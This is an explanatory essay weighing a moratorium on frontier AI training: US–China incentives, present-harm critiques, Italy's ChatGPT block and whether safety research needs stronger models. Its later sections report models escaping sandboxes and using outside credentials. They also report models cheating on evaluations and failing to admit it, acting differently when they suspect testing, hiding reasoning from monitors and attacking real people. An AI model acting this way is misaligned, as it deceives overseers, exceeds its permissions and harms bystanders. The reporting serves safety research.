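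The safety reviews would be fairly easy to run within one country. A company would explain to a regulator why its next model was safe, much as an aircraft maker does, and the regulator would keep the company's secrets. But there is no neutral regulator between countries. If American developers had to show their methods to a panel with Chinese members, the US government would assume that China was getting the methods too. Any secret project could use those methods, which would make the pause harder to sustain. A plain ban avoids this problem only because it has no procedure for approving anything.

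Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could control compute well enough to sustain a moratorium for a few years, but that hidden progress in algorithms might defeat a much longer one. He worries most that enforcement would concentrate power, especially if one country used military dominance to impose the rules or if governments merged all frontier work into a single project. He also worries that democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states, and he thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this risk. He still supports working towards restraint, but he accepts that these dangers could eventually outweigh the benefits even if some risk from misaligned AI remained.

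### Would China and the United States agree?

Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wants the two countries to negotiate a freeze. In The Contrarian's interview *What Do Dictators and Rogue AI Have in Common?*, she named the two dangers that worry her most. One is that terrorists or hostile states will use AI to make biological weapons or to attack power, water and financial systems. The other is that groups of AI agents will escape human control, and she said there had been evidence of this in recent weeks.

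Getting China to agree to a freeze would be difficult. At the first formal talks on AI risk, held in Geneva in 2024, American officials found that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic question and preferred to discuss export controls. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Later in 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Even that largely uncontroversial statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*.

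Seth Center, who led the American delegation in Geneva, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that more Chinese researchers take the risks seriously now than they did then, and that China's leaders speak about them a little more openly. But he thinks Beijing may be happy to let the United States agonise over safety while Chinese companies sell their models around the world.

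In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round set for November, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reports that earlier talks had covered warnings about incidents serious enough to affect national security. These steps fall far short of a freeze. In the six-stage path that Scher and colleagues sketch, a secure channel belongs to the second stage, and negotiations on a training ban begin in the third.

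Some supporters think the two countries could agree out of self-interest. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may make agreement look harder than it is. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is rushing, you have good reason to rush as well. But the risk might fall to 10% if neither country rushed. In that case, rushing while the rival waits would add 40 percentage points of risk, and winning may not be worth that. Each country would want to do whatever it expected the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

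Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a formal model of this choice. Two countries each decide whether to race or pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both, and if it paused there is none. But a country that pauses while its rival races is less likely to win. Each country will keep to a joint pause if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × q − 1.

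Here C is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the 85% chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two equal countries (W = 1, σ = 0.1, q = 0.5), a government will keep to a pause as long as its rival does if it thinks catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good (C ≥ 1.6). To pause while its rival races, it would have to think catastrophe about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, the countries could settle into either a joint pause or a race, depending on whether they trust each other. If losing safely still had some benefits (W = 0.7), the threshold for a joint pause would fall to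 about 0.8.

A government that believed in a 15% risk of extinction would easily pass these thresholds. But Roussel and colleagues treat the danger as a fact that both governments accept, and the two may not see it the same way. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whose view appears in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, says that China's leaders don't see AI as an existential threat. Chinese companies have limited computing power, so AI that improves itself looks a long way off to them. The evidence in the paper that governments are becoming more worried comes mostly from open letters, American polls and safety summits in 2023 and 2024, and says little about opinion in Beijing. (Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.)

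The same formula suggests why China might distrust an American offer. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both do the same thing. That country gains from a joint pause however mild the catastrophe would be, because the pause preserves its lead. Its rival keeps to the pause only if catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as victory would be good. The country that is behind, currently China, therefore needs more persuading.

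The model also leaves out any harm from delay. When both countries pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, with no risk. The result therefore can't show that the benefits of a moratorium outweigh its near-term harms.

### Which safeguards conflict

Supporters have a design feature for most of the harms that opponents predict.

| Alleged harm | Feature meant to remove it | How it would work |
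|---|---|---|
| Safety research stalls | Exemption for safety research | The technical body in the draft treaty could exempt safety evaluations. Carlsmith would also make room for alignment research done by AI. |
| People lose the benefits of AI | Continued use of existing models | Monitored data centres keep running them, and work on specific applications continues. |
| Computing power builds up and capabilities jump when the pause ends | Cap on chips | The Council could limit yearly production, and the treaty restricts research on better chips. |
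| Careless developers or rival countries take the lead | Verification | Inspectors track chips and check training runs, and countries punish those that cheat or stay out. |
| A temporary halt becomes permanent | Conditions for lifting the pause | Scher and colleagues would wait for a record of success in alignment. Carlsmith would review each new level of capability. |
| Enforcement becomes oppressive | Limits on the enforcers | Supporters suggest narrow powers, transparency, expiry dates and several independent overseers. |

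Some of these features conflict. An exemption for safety research makes verification harder, because a large run to test an alignment technique uses the same chips and much of the same code as a run to build a stronger model. Inspectors would have to judge what the run was for, and a developer breaking the rules would call it safety research. Closer inspection would also show them more of the methods that a rival wanted.

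If data centres keep running existing models, a country that breaks the treaty already has the chips it needs to resume training, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Destroying the chips and the factories might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI, so they chose to keep both the chips and the factories. A cap on chip production could also limit the use of existing models. The draft allows for replacing worn-out chips and for modest growth, but if demand grew quickly, people would face higher prices or have to wait.

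The safeguard against lifting the pause too early could also keep it in place after the conditions for lifting it are met. Because the Council decides by consensus, neither the United States nor China could loosen the rules without the other's agreement, however strong the evidence that the next model was safe. A government that was behind in AI, or that preferred the status quo, could prolong the pause indefinitely.

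## The view that harms already happening should come first

Belrose, Carlsmith and Amodei disagree about a moratorium, but they all weigh it against a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Other critics think this is the wrong comparison. AI already harms people through fraud, false answers, biased decisions, fake images and badly paid work, and these critics doubt that halting the training of stronger models would help the people harmed.

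### The replies to the 2023 letter

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the open letter within three days. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their paper on the risks of large language models, and they disliked being associated with it. Their reply, published by Gebru's research institute DAIR (2023), listed ongoing harms that they thought the letter had ignored. They wrote that companies exploit workers and take other people's data to build their products, that synthetic text and images spread prejudice and make information less trustworthy, and that power is becoming concentrated in a few hands.

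They also objected to phrases like "powerful digital minds", because describing a machine as an agent takes the blame off the people who built it. They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for their products' output. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Alex Hanna and Bender later listed more concrete harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, including wrongful arrests, defamation, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice.

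The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more practical case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. For each fear in the letter, they named a version of the problem that already existed. In response to its warning about floods of propaganda, they said they worried more about people relying on false answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On the question of whether AI should take all the jobs, they pointed to companies that had used artists' work without payment, and to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT. They preferred to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical tool.

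Narayanan and Kapoor treated loss of control as science fiction. That view is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have attacked a company without being told to, but their points about CNET and the artists don't depend on that view.

They also thought that alarm about AI works as advertising, because it makes the products sound more powerful than they are. That suspicion was still around in September 2026, when The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted that people had sometimes dismissed executives' warnings as marketing. Marketing explains executives' warnings better than it explains those of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left the industry that week. According to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with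 our lives".

Amodei's plan would only partly meet the 2023 demands. Giving outside evaluators access would improve transparency, but the public would still not learn what data a model was trained on, and artists would not be paid. Like a moratorium on training, pacing would also not affect today's products.

The critics claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms, and that a halt to training would leave those harms in place. People who expect newer models to behave better also claim that a halt would delay the fixes.

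### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

A 2023 editorial in Nature, which the AI Now Institute excerpts on its site, described how fear of an all-powerful machine might crowd out attention to existing harms. According to the editorial, this fear makes countries compete to build such a machine, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation, and it also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

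*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this kind of argument into steps and finds each one doubtful. Investment in AI rose along with talk of extinction, but ChatGPT's success could easily have caused both. Even if the talk brought in money, that wouldn't mean anyone neglected present harms as a result. The paper does acknowledge that executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while recommending self-regulation.

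Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts ordinary people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across topics.

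Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table gives the main effects of reading about existential risk, in points on each scale, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

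| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051), and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

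This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias or lost jobs. But a participant can give every harm a higher score, whereas a parliament that spends a week on superintelligence has one week less for everything else. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure what legislators, funders or editors do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, also leaves that question open, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

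Government action since then gives some support to both sides. The White House accord of September 2026 concentrates on dangerous capabilities and offers little to someone wrongly arrested or denied a flat. That fits the critics' account, although the same officials might have ignored discrimination anyway. Meanwhile, regulators with a legal duty to handle present harms have continued to do so. Italy's data protection authority reports that in 2025 it worked on deepfakes, AI in schools, aggressive telemarketing, workers' rights, age checks and health data (Garante Privacy, 2026).

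Campaigners also have a selfish reason not to neglect present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for a foundation that campaigns on AI, found in message tests that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. They write that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. If so, those campaigns can't have drawn much public attention away from other issues, though they may still have taken up officials' time.

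### What a training halt would leave in place

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that pausing development "does nothing to redress the harms of already deployed models". This is true almost by definition for most of the harms on the critics' lists. During a pause, a landlord could still use a biased program to choose tenants, and a fraudster could still write scam messages with a chatbot. Supporters of a moratorium mostly accept this, and Scher and colleagues would deliberately keep existing models running.

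Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, are even harder to control. Once copies are on thousands of computers, the developer can't recall them. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of a 4-gigabyte model, based on Meta's LLaMA, that ran on a 2020 MacBook Air and was roughly as capable as GPT-3. Inspectors under the draft treaty would look for clusters more powerful than 16 specialised chips, so they would miss a model running on a laptop.

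A moratorium would affect some existing harms, because they come from making models. It would reduce the demand for new training data and for some of the people who label and correct it. That might spare a few workers from disturbing material, but they would also lose the income. A moratorium would not compensate artists for work that companies have already used. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, which a government could do with or without a pause.

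A halt could also keep some harms from growing. Each new open-weight model adds to the number that can't be withdrawn, and a stronger one may be more useful to fraudsters. A halt would do less to limit fake images and cloned voices if developers could train better generators within the compute limit.

This claim is a good reason not to rely on a moratorium alone. It doesn't show that a moratorium would do damage, unless politicians treated the pause as their whole AI policy and dropped other measures. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to happen, and called the pause a "feel-good" measure that distracts from harder debates.

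### Do the fixes come with newer models?

A pause could prolong present harms if developers usually fix them in the next model. False answers are a useful example because developers can reduce them in more than one way.

When a model can't answer a factual question correctly, it can either decline to answer or give a wrong answer. A developer can reduce wrong answers by building a stronger model that gets more questions right, or by training the current one to decline questions it can't answer correctly.

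Developers partly control how often a model guesses. If they give it no credit for saying "I don't know", they teach it to guess, however much it knows.

Capability still matters, because a model that knows more has fewer chances to guess. If a is the share of questions a model answers correctly and g is how often it guesses on the rest, the share of all questions that it gets wrong is

(1 − a) × g.

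Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. When they don't know the answer, the first guesses 60% of the time and the second 10%, so the first gets 24% of all questions wrong and the second 4%. To cut its errors to 4% through knowledge alone, the first model would have to answer about 93% of questions correctly. Teaching it to admit ignorance looks much easier, though a developer can overdo it, since a model that declined every question would never guess but would be useless.

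Developers could probably make this change during a pause. Even the draft treaty would allow some further training of existing models, and a looser moratorium would allow more. Teaching a model when to decline should also take far less compute than building one. Some other improvements may need a new model, and a halt would delay those. But if a company trains its models to guess, the false answers result from that training rather than from a moratorium.

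### Italy's block on ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023 an Italian regulator suspended ChatGPT because of present harms. The order left OpenAI free to train new models, so it was close to the opposite of a moratorium on training, but it gives an idea of what a sudden stop can achieve and what users lose.

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The regulator saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model. It also objected that ChatGPT's answers about people were not always accurate, and that nobody checked users' ages although the service was meant for people aged 13 or over, according to DataGuidance (2023). By 1 April Italians could no longer use ChatGPT in the normal way.

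The Garante settled its conditions on 11 April and published them the next day. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the most urgent ones, as the regulator explained in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). It told the company to:

- publish a clear notice about how ChatGPT uses personal data, and show it to Italians before they register;
- ask new users to declare that they are adults, and put an age gate in front of returning ones;
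- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible;
- let people object to the use of their data for training;
- run an information campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online by 15 May;
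- submit a plan by 31 May for a proper age-verification system, to be working by 30 September.

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after the block began and 17 days after the Garante set its terms. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI had added information for users and non-users, a way to have inaccurate information erased, and a form that let any European user keep their chats out of training. ANSA (2023) reported that some of the new information also went to people outside Europe. OpenAI still had to run the information campaign and introduce real age verification.

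That is fast for a regulator, and OpenAI did not need a new model to make the changes. But the result was mostly better paperwork and new rights. People could ask OpenAI to erase a false statement about them, but ChatGPT could still generate new ones. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noted that it was still unclear whether OpenAI had lawfully collected the personal data it had already trained on, or would delete that data on request.

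### What Italian programmers lost

The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the block as a natural experiment in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured how Italians' activity changed from the four working days before the block to the four after, and compared this with the change among Austrian, French and Spanish users.

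They found no significant overall effect on how much code Italians produced or how good it was, but Italians closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks. On an average day, about 1.4% of all users in the sample closed at least one issue, and the block cut the share among Italians by almost half a percentage point.

Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT, though the effect shrank within days. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that beginners had been losing time on answers they couldn't tell were faulty, but they can't rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction.

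The first version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, April 2023), reported a much more alarming result, that output had fallen by around 50% for two working days. Output here meant the chance that a user would publish a new software release, which about 2.4% of users did on a given day. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of output showed no significant change even in that version. The 2024 paper replaces it, so the 50% figure is not a sound estimate of the effect of the block.

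Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. They compared developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all. Losing ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing one another's code rose by 9.6%.

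Bonabi and colleagues also found that beginners gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with beginners improving when they lost it. They argue that four days are too short to capture work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. That is a good reason to prefer their estimate for a block lasting weeks, and Kreitmeir and Raschky's for the first few days. The two studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output, so the difference in time periods may not fully explain their different results.

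Both estimates may understate the effect of losing AI completely, because Italian programmers still had GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, and many looked for a way around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google's index of searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, was 52 points higher in Italy on the first working day than they would have expected without the block, and about 21 points higher on average over the week. Use of Tor bridges, a harder-to-detect way into an anonymity network, rose by about 9%.

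A moratorium on training would not impose these losses, because people would keep the tools they have. The Italian figures apply to measures that take a product away, like the 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A training moratorium would also be harder to evade than a ban on a product, because anyone can install a VPN in minutes but a company can't use one to hide a large data centre.

### Would a pause free regulators or absorb them?

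The rest of the Italian case shows that the pace of AI had little to do with why laws and institutions were behind, though supporters hope they would catch up during a pause. The Garante opened formal proceedings against OpenAI in January 2024. In February the Irish data protection authority recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its European base, which made Ireland the lead regulator under EU law. The Garante still fined OpenAI €15 million that November, arguing that the violations had ended before the Irish authority took charge. The court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge never examined whether OpenAI had broken data protection law (PPC Land, 2026).

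That took almost three years from the first order, and a halt on training would not have shortened it. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations, but the annulled fine was the only final decision any European authority had reached about ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The same article describes a pause that a regulator used well. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The pause lasted nearly a year, during which the authority asked the board of European data protection regulators for a formal opinion and got the first Europe-wide guidance on personal data in AI models. Meta made it easier for people to object, removed identifying details from the data and added filters to its models'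 output. The pause worked because it stopped the specific practice in dispute, and Meta could not start again until it had dealt with the regulator's objections. A general moratorium would give regulators time, but not this leverage over a company's existing products.

A moratorium would save regulators some work. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, began 2025 with an order against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that millions of people had downloaded within days, and fewer new frontier models would mean fewer such emergencies. But most of the Garante's other work that year had little to do with frontier models, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected new risks to come mainly from the thousands of applications that companies build on existing models. Such applications would keep appearing during a pause.

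Enforcing the pause would also create work, such as registering chips and approving training runs. Few data protection lawyers would move to this work, so it would compete with work on existing harms mainly for money and for people who understand machine learning. A government could hire separate staff for each, but it would have to bid against AI companies for the same specialists.

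## Whether safety research needs stronger models

Supporters want a moratorium mainly to give safety researchers time to catch up. Whether researchers would catch up depends on how much they can still learn from today's models and how much faster they would learn from stronger ones.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that studying 2023's models would have been like doing psychology on bacteria, but that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. These claims count against an early pause but in favour of a later one, since researchers now have models worth spending the time on.

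Amodei's comparisons of models to bacteria and a gold mine don't settle when to pause development. If three years made models much more useful for safety research, a fourth might make them more useful still, and the same reasoning would justify delaying a pause again. But if the newer models already offer almost endless material for research, researchers don't need next year's model to keep them busy. One of Belrose's commenters also pointed out that capabilities would stand still during a pause, so slower safety research need not mean falling further behind.

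### Behaviour that comes with capability

Some of what safety researchers most want to study, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested, barely existed until recently. A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking could pass every test and then misbehave in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

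Anthropic also looks for suspicion that a model doesn't put into words. An investigator examines a transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the suspicion affected something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

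Models can also now work out more without writing down their reasoning. Monitors often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. AISI gave models maths problems to solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before got beyond problems that would take about six minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the AISI report on these tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than they expected.

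GPT-4 would have been a poor subject for this research, which supports Amodei's 2023 view. But not all misbehaviour increases with capability. AISI also ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each and caught all five cheating, for instance by looking up answers online or getting around network restrictions. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the stronger models did not cheat more than the weaker ones, and that AISI attributed the differences to training.

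Other behaviour falls in between. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a software project run by real people. AISI later replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model attacked just as often, usually after concluding on bad grounds that the person was simulated. AISI saw such convenient reasoning more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Claude models, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. However, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in models from other companies, so researchers would not need a stronger Claude to study this behaviour.

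Stronger models are also harder to study. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, so researchers must keep rebuilding their tests. How a model will behave when it suspects a test is also hard to predict. OpenAI expected models that think a lot about how they will be graded to behave better in tests than in real use, but these models respected warnings more often in real use.

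Researchers studying a stronger model therefore have more behaviour to explain, and their evidence about it is less trustworthy. It's not obvious that they would learn more from a month studying it than from a month studying a weaker model.

### AI that does safety research

Stronger models might help safety research more as assistants than as subjects of study. Anthropic knew of four incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during security tests. To look for others, it had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. Anthropic reports that Claude found the four incidents again and nothing else as serious. At a minute per transcript, one person working full-time would have needed more than 75 years to do the same review.

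OpenAI uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour in its other models. An agent changes the task or the surroundings, watches how the model responds, and adapts its next attempt. OpenAI says these agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones. Using one frontier model to monitor another as it works has also become common, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

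OpenAI also uses automated attackers in training. The attackers learn to hide malicious instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, and the model learns to ignore those instructions. On OpenAI's internal test, the share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, which means successful attacks became about 18 times rarer.

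People could keep using these assistants during a moratorium on training, and the assistants might help safety research more then than they do now. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI speeds up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That estimate covers AI research in general, so much of the speedup goes to making models more capable. During a pause, safety researchers could still work faster with AI help, while the models they were studying stayed the same.

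Safety researchers would still have to work with the current assistants' faults, though. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in an exercise on biological threats and found it highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Safety research needs that judgement too. AISI also warns that cheating is especially dangerous in work whose results are hard to check, such as AI safety research. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, they described it and called it wrong less than half the time. Stronger models might make fewer of these mistakes, which is a reason to want them, but only if people could tell that the models weren't just hiding their mistakes better.

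### Why newer models behave better

Newer models often behave better than the ones they replace, so a pause could leave people with worse-behaved AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. Other tests deliberately put the models in difficult situations, so the rates below are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

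| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy that was outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with written instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |

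Anthropic saw a similarly large improvement. It tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Most of the tasks could only be solved by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in another set of simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model.

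Newer models are usually also more capable, so it is hard to tell whether capability caused the improvement. Several results suggest that training methods mattered more. Claude Opus 5.5 is worse than Mythos 5.2 at finding security bugs, but it broke out of the sandbox almost as rarely, in 3.3% of scenarios. In OpenAI's office test, the GPT-5.6 version called Terra had a lower rate of unintended outcomes than Sol (13.5%), although it did worse on OpenAI's health benchmarks. Giving Sol written instructions cut its rate by more than half without any new training.

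The trend isn't perfectly steady either, as Anthropic found Mythos 5 slightly less well behaved than the earlier Mythos Preview. Some evidence does suggest that more capable models behave better. Claude Sonnet 5 fell short of the more capable Opus and Mythos models in Anthropic's alignment tests. But these models may also have been trained differently, so the comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of training.

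OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to changes at every stage of training, from the choice of pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. If a moratorium allowed some further training, developers could use the better grading on models they already have, but to change the pre-training data they would have to train a new model from scratch. A moratorium that limited capability might let them build a better-behaved replacement of the same strength, but a strict limit on compute, like the one in the draft treaty, would not.

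The new models may also behave worse than their test results suggest. Mythos 5.2, which broke out least often, also voiced more suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models, apart from Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards. cheema complains that Anthropic measured how common this suspicion was but gave little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and cautions that a score of zero on the decoy test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

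A better-behaved model can still be more dangerous if it does more damage when it misbehaves. In AISI's weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64% of episodes. When it did try, it escaped undetected 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, so roughly one episode in six ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off, and its monitor could see only the model's actions, not its reasoning. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Mythos Preview's safety report, Anthropic had already judged that model to be both its best-aligned so far and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk.

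### How much is left to learn

The investigation of the July incident illustrates the backlog. Järviniemi and colleagues published their findings on 23 October, about three months after the incident, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks later. By the time the researchers had a reasonable account of one kind of misbehaviour in Mythos 5, people were moving on to a different model. Researchers could have used a pause at that point to find out why the model reasoned as it did, or to test a remedy.

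Interpretability research has older problems still to solve. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers in 2023 found combinations of neurons that seemed to represent single concepts, including one for "God", in an artificially simple network of 512 neurons. By 2024 and 2025, the methods that had worked on such simple networks were failing on real language models. Different teams mapped the same AI and got different results, and attempts to use the maps as lie detectors generally did no better than simpler methods.

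This history can support either side. The lessons researchers learned from very small models did not carry over, and Belrose said the same of the theory that safety researchers produced before GPT-3. But the researchers discovered that their lessons did not carry over by studying language models that already existed, and they still have to explain how those models work.

A more recent result did not depend on a frontier model. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model. He estimated that about 90% of its "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive and negative activations of each neuron, counted separately) have one main function. Researchers had long believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make the neurons very hard to interpret. Cammarata now thinks they misread the early evidence, much of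 which came from early models.

Some people at OpenAI greeted this as a historic breakthrough. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz calls it an important result, but he points out that the jump from understanding 1.7% of neurons to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, and he doesn't think it means that anyone will soon solve interpretability. Cammarata himself credits better tools and modern models. So the field may have needed something stronger than its first toy networks, but a moratorium would not have prevented this work.

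### How productive would the research have to be?

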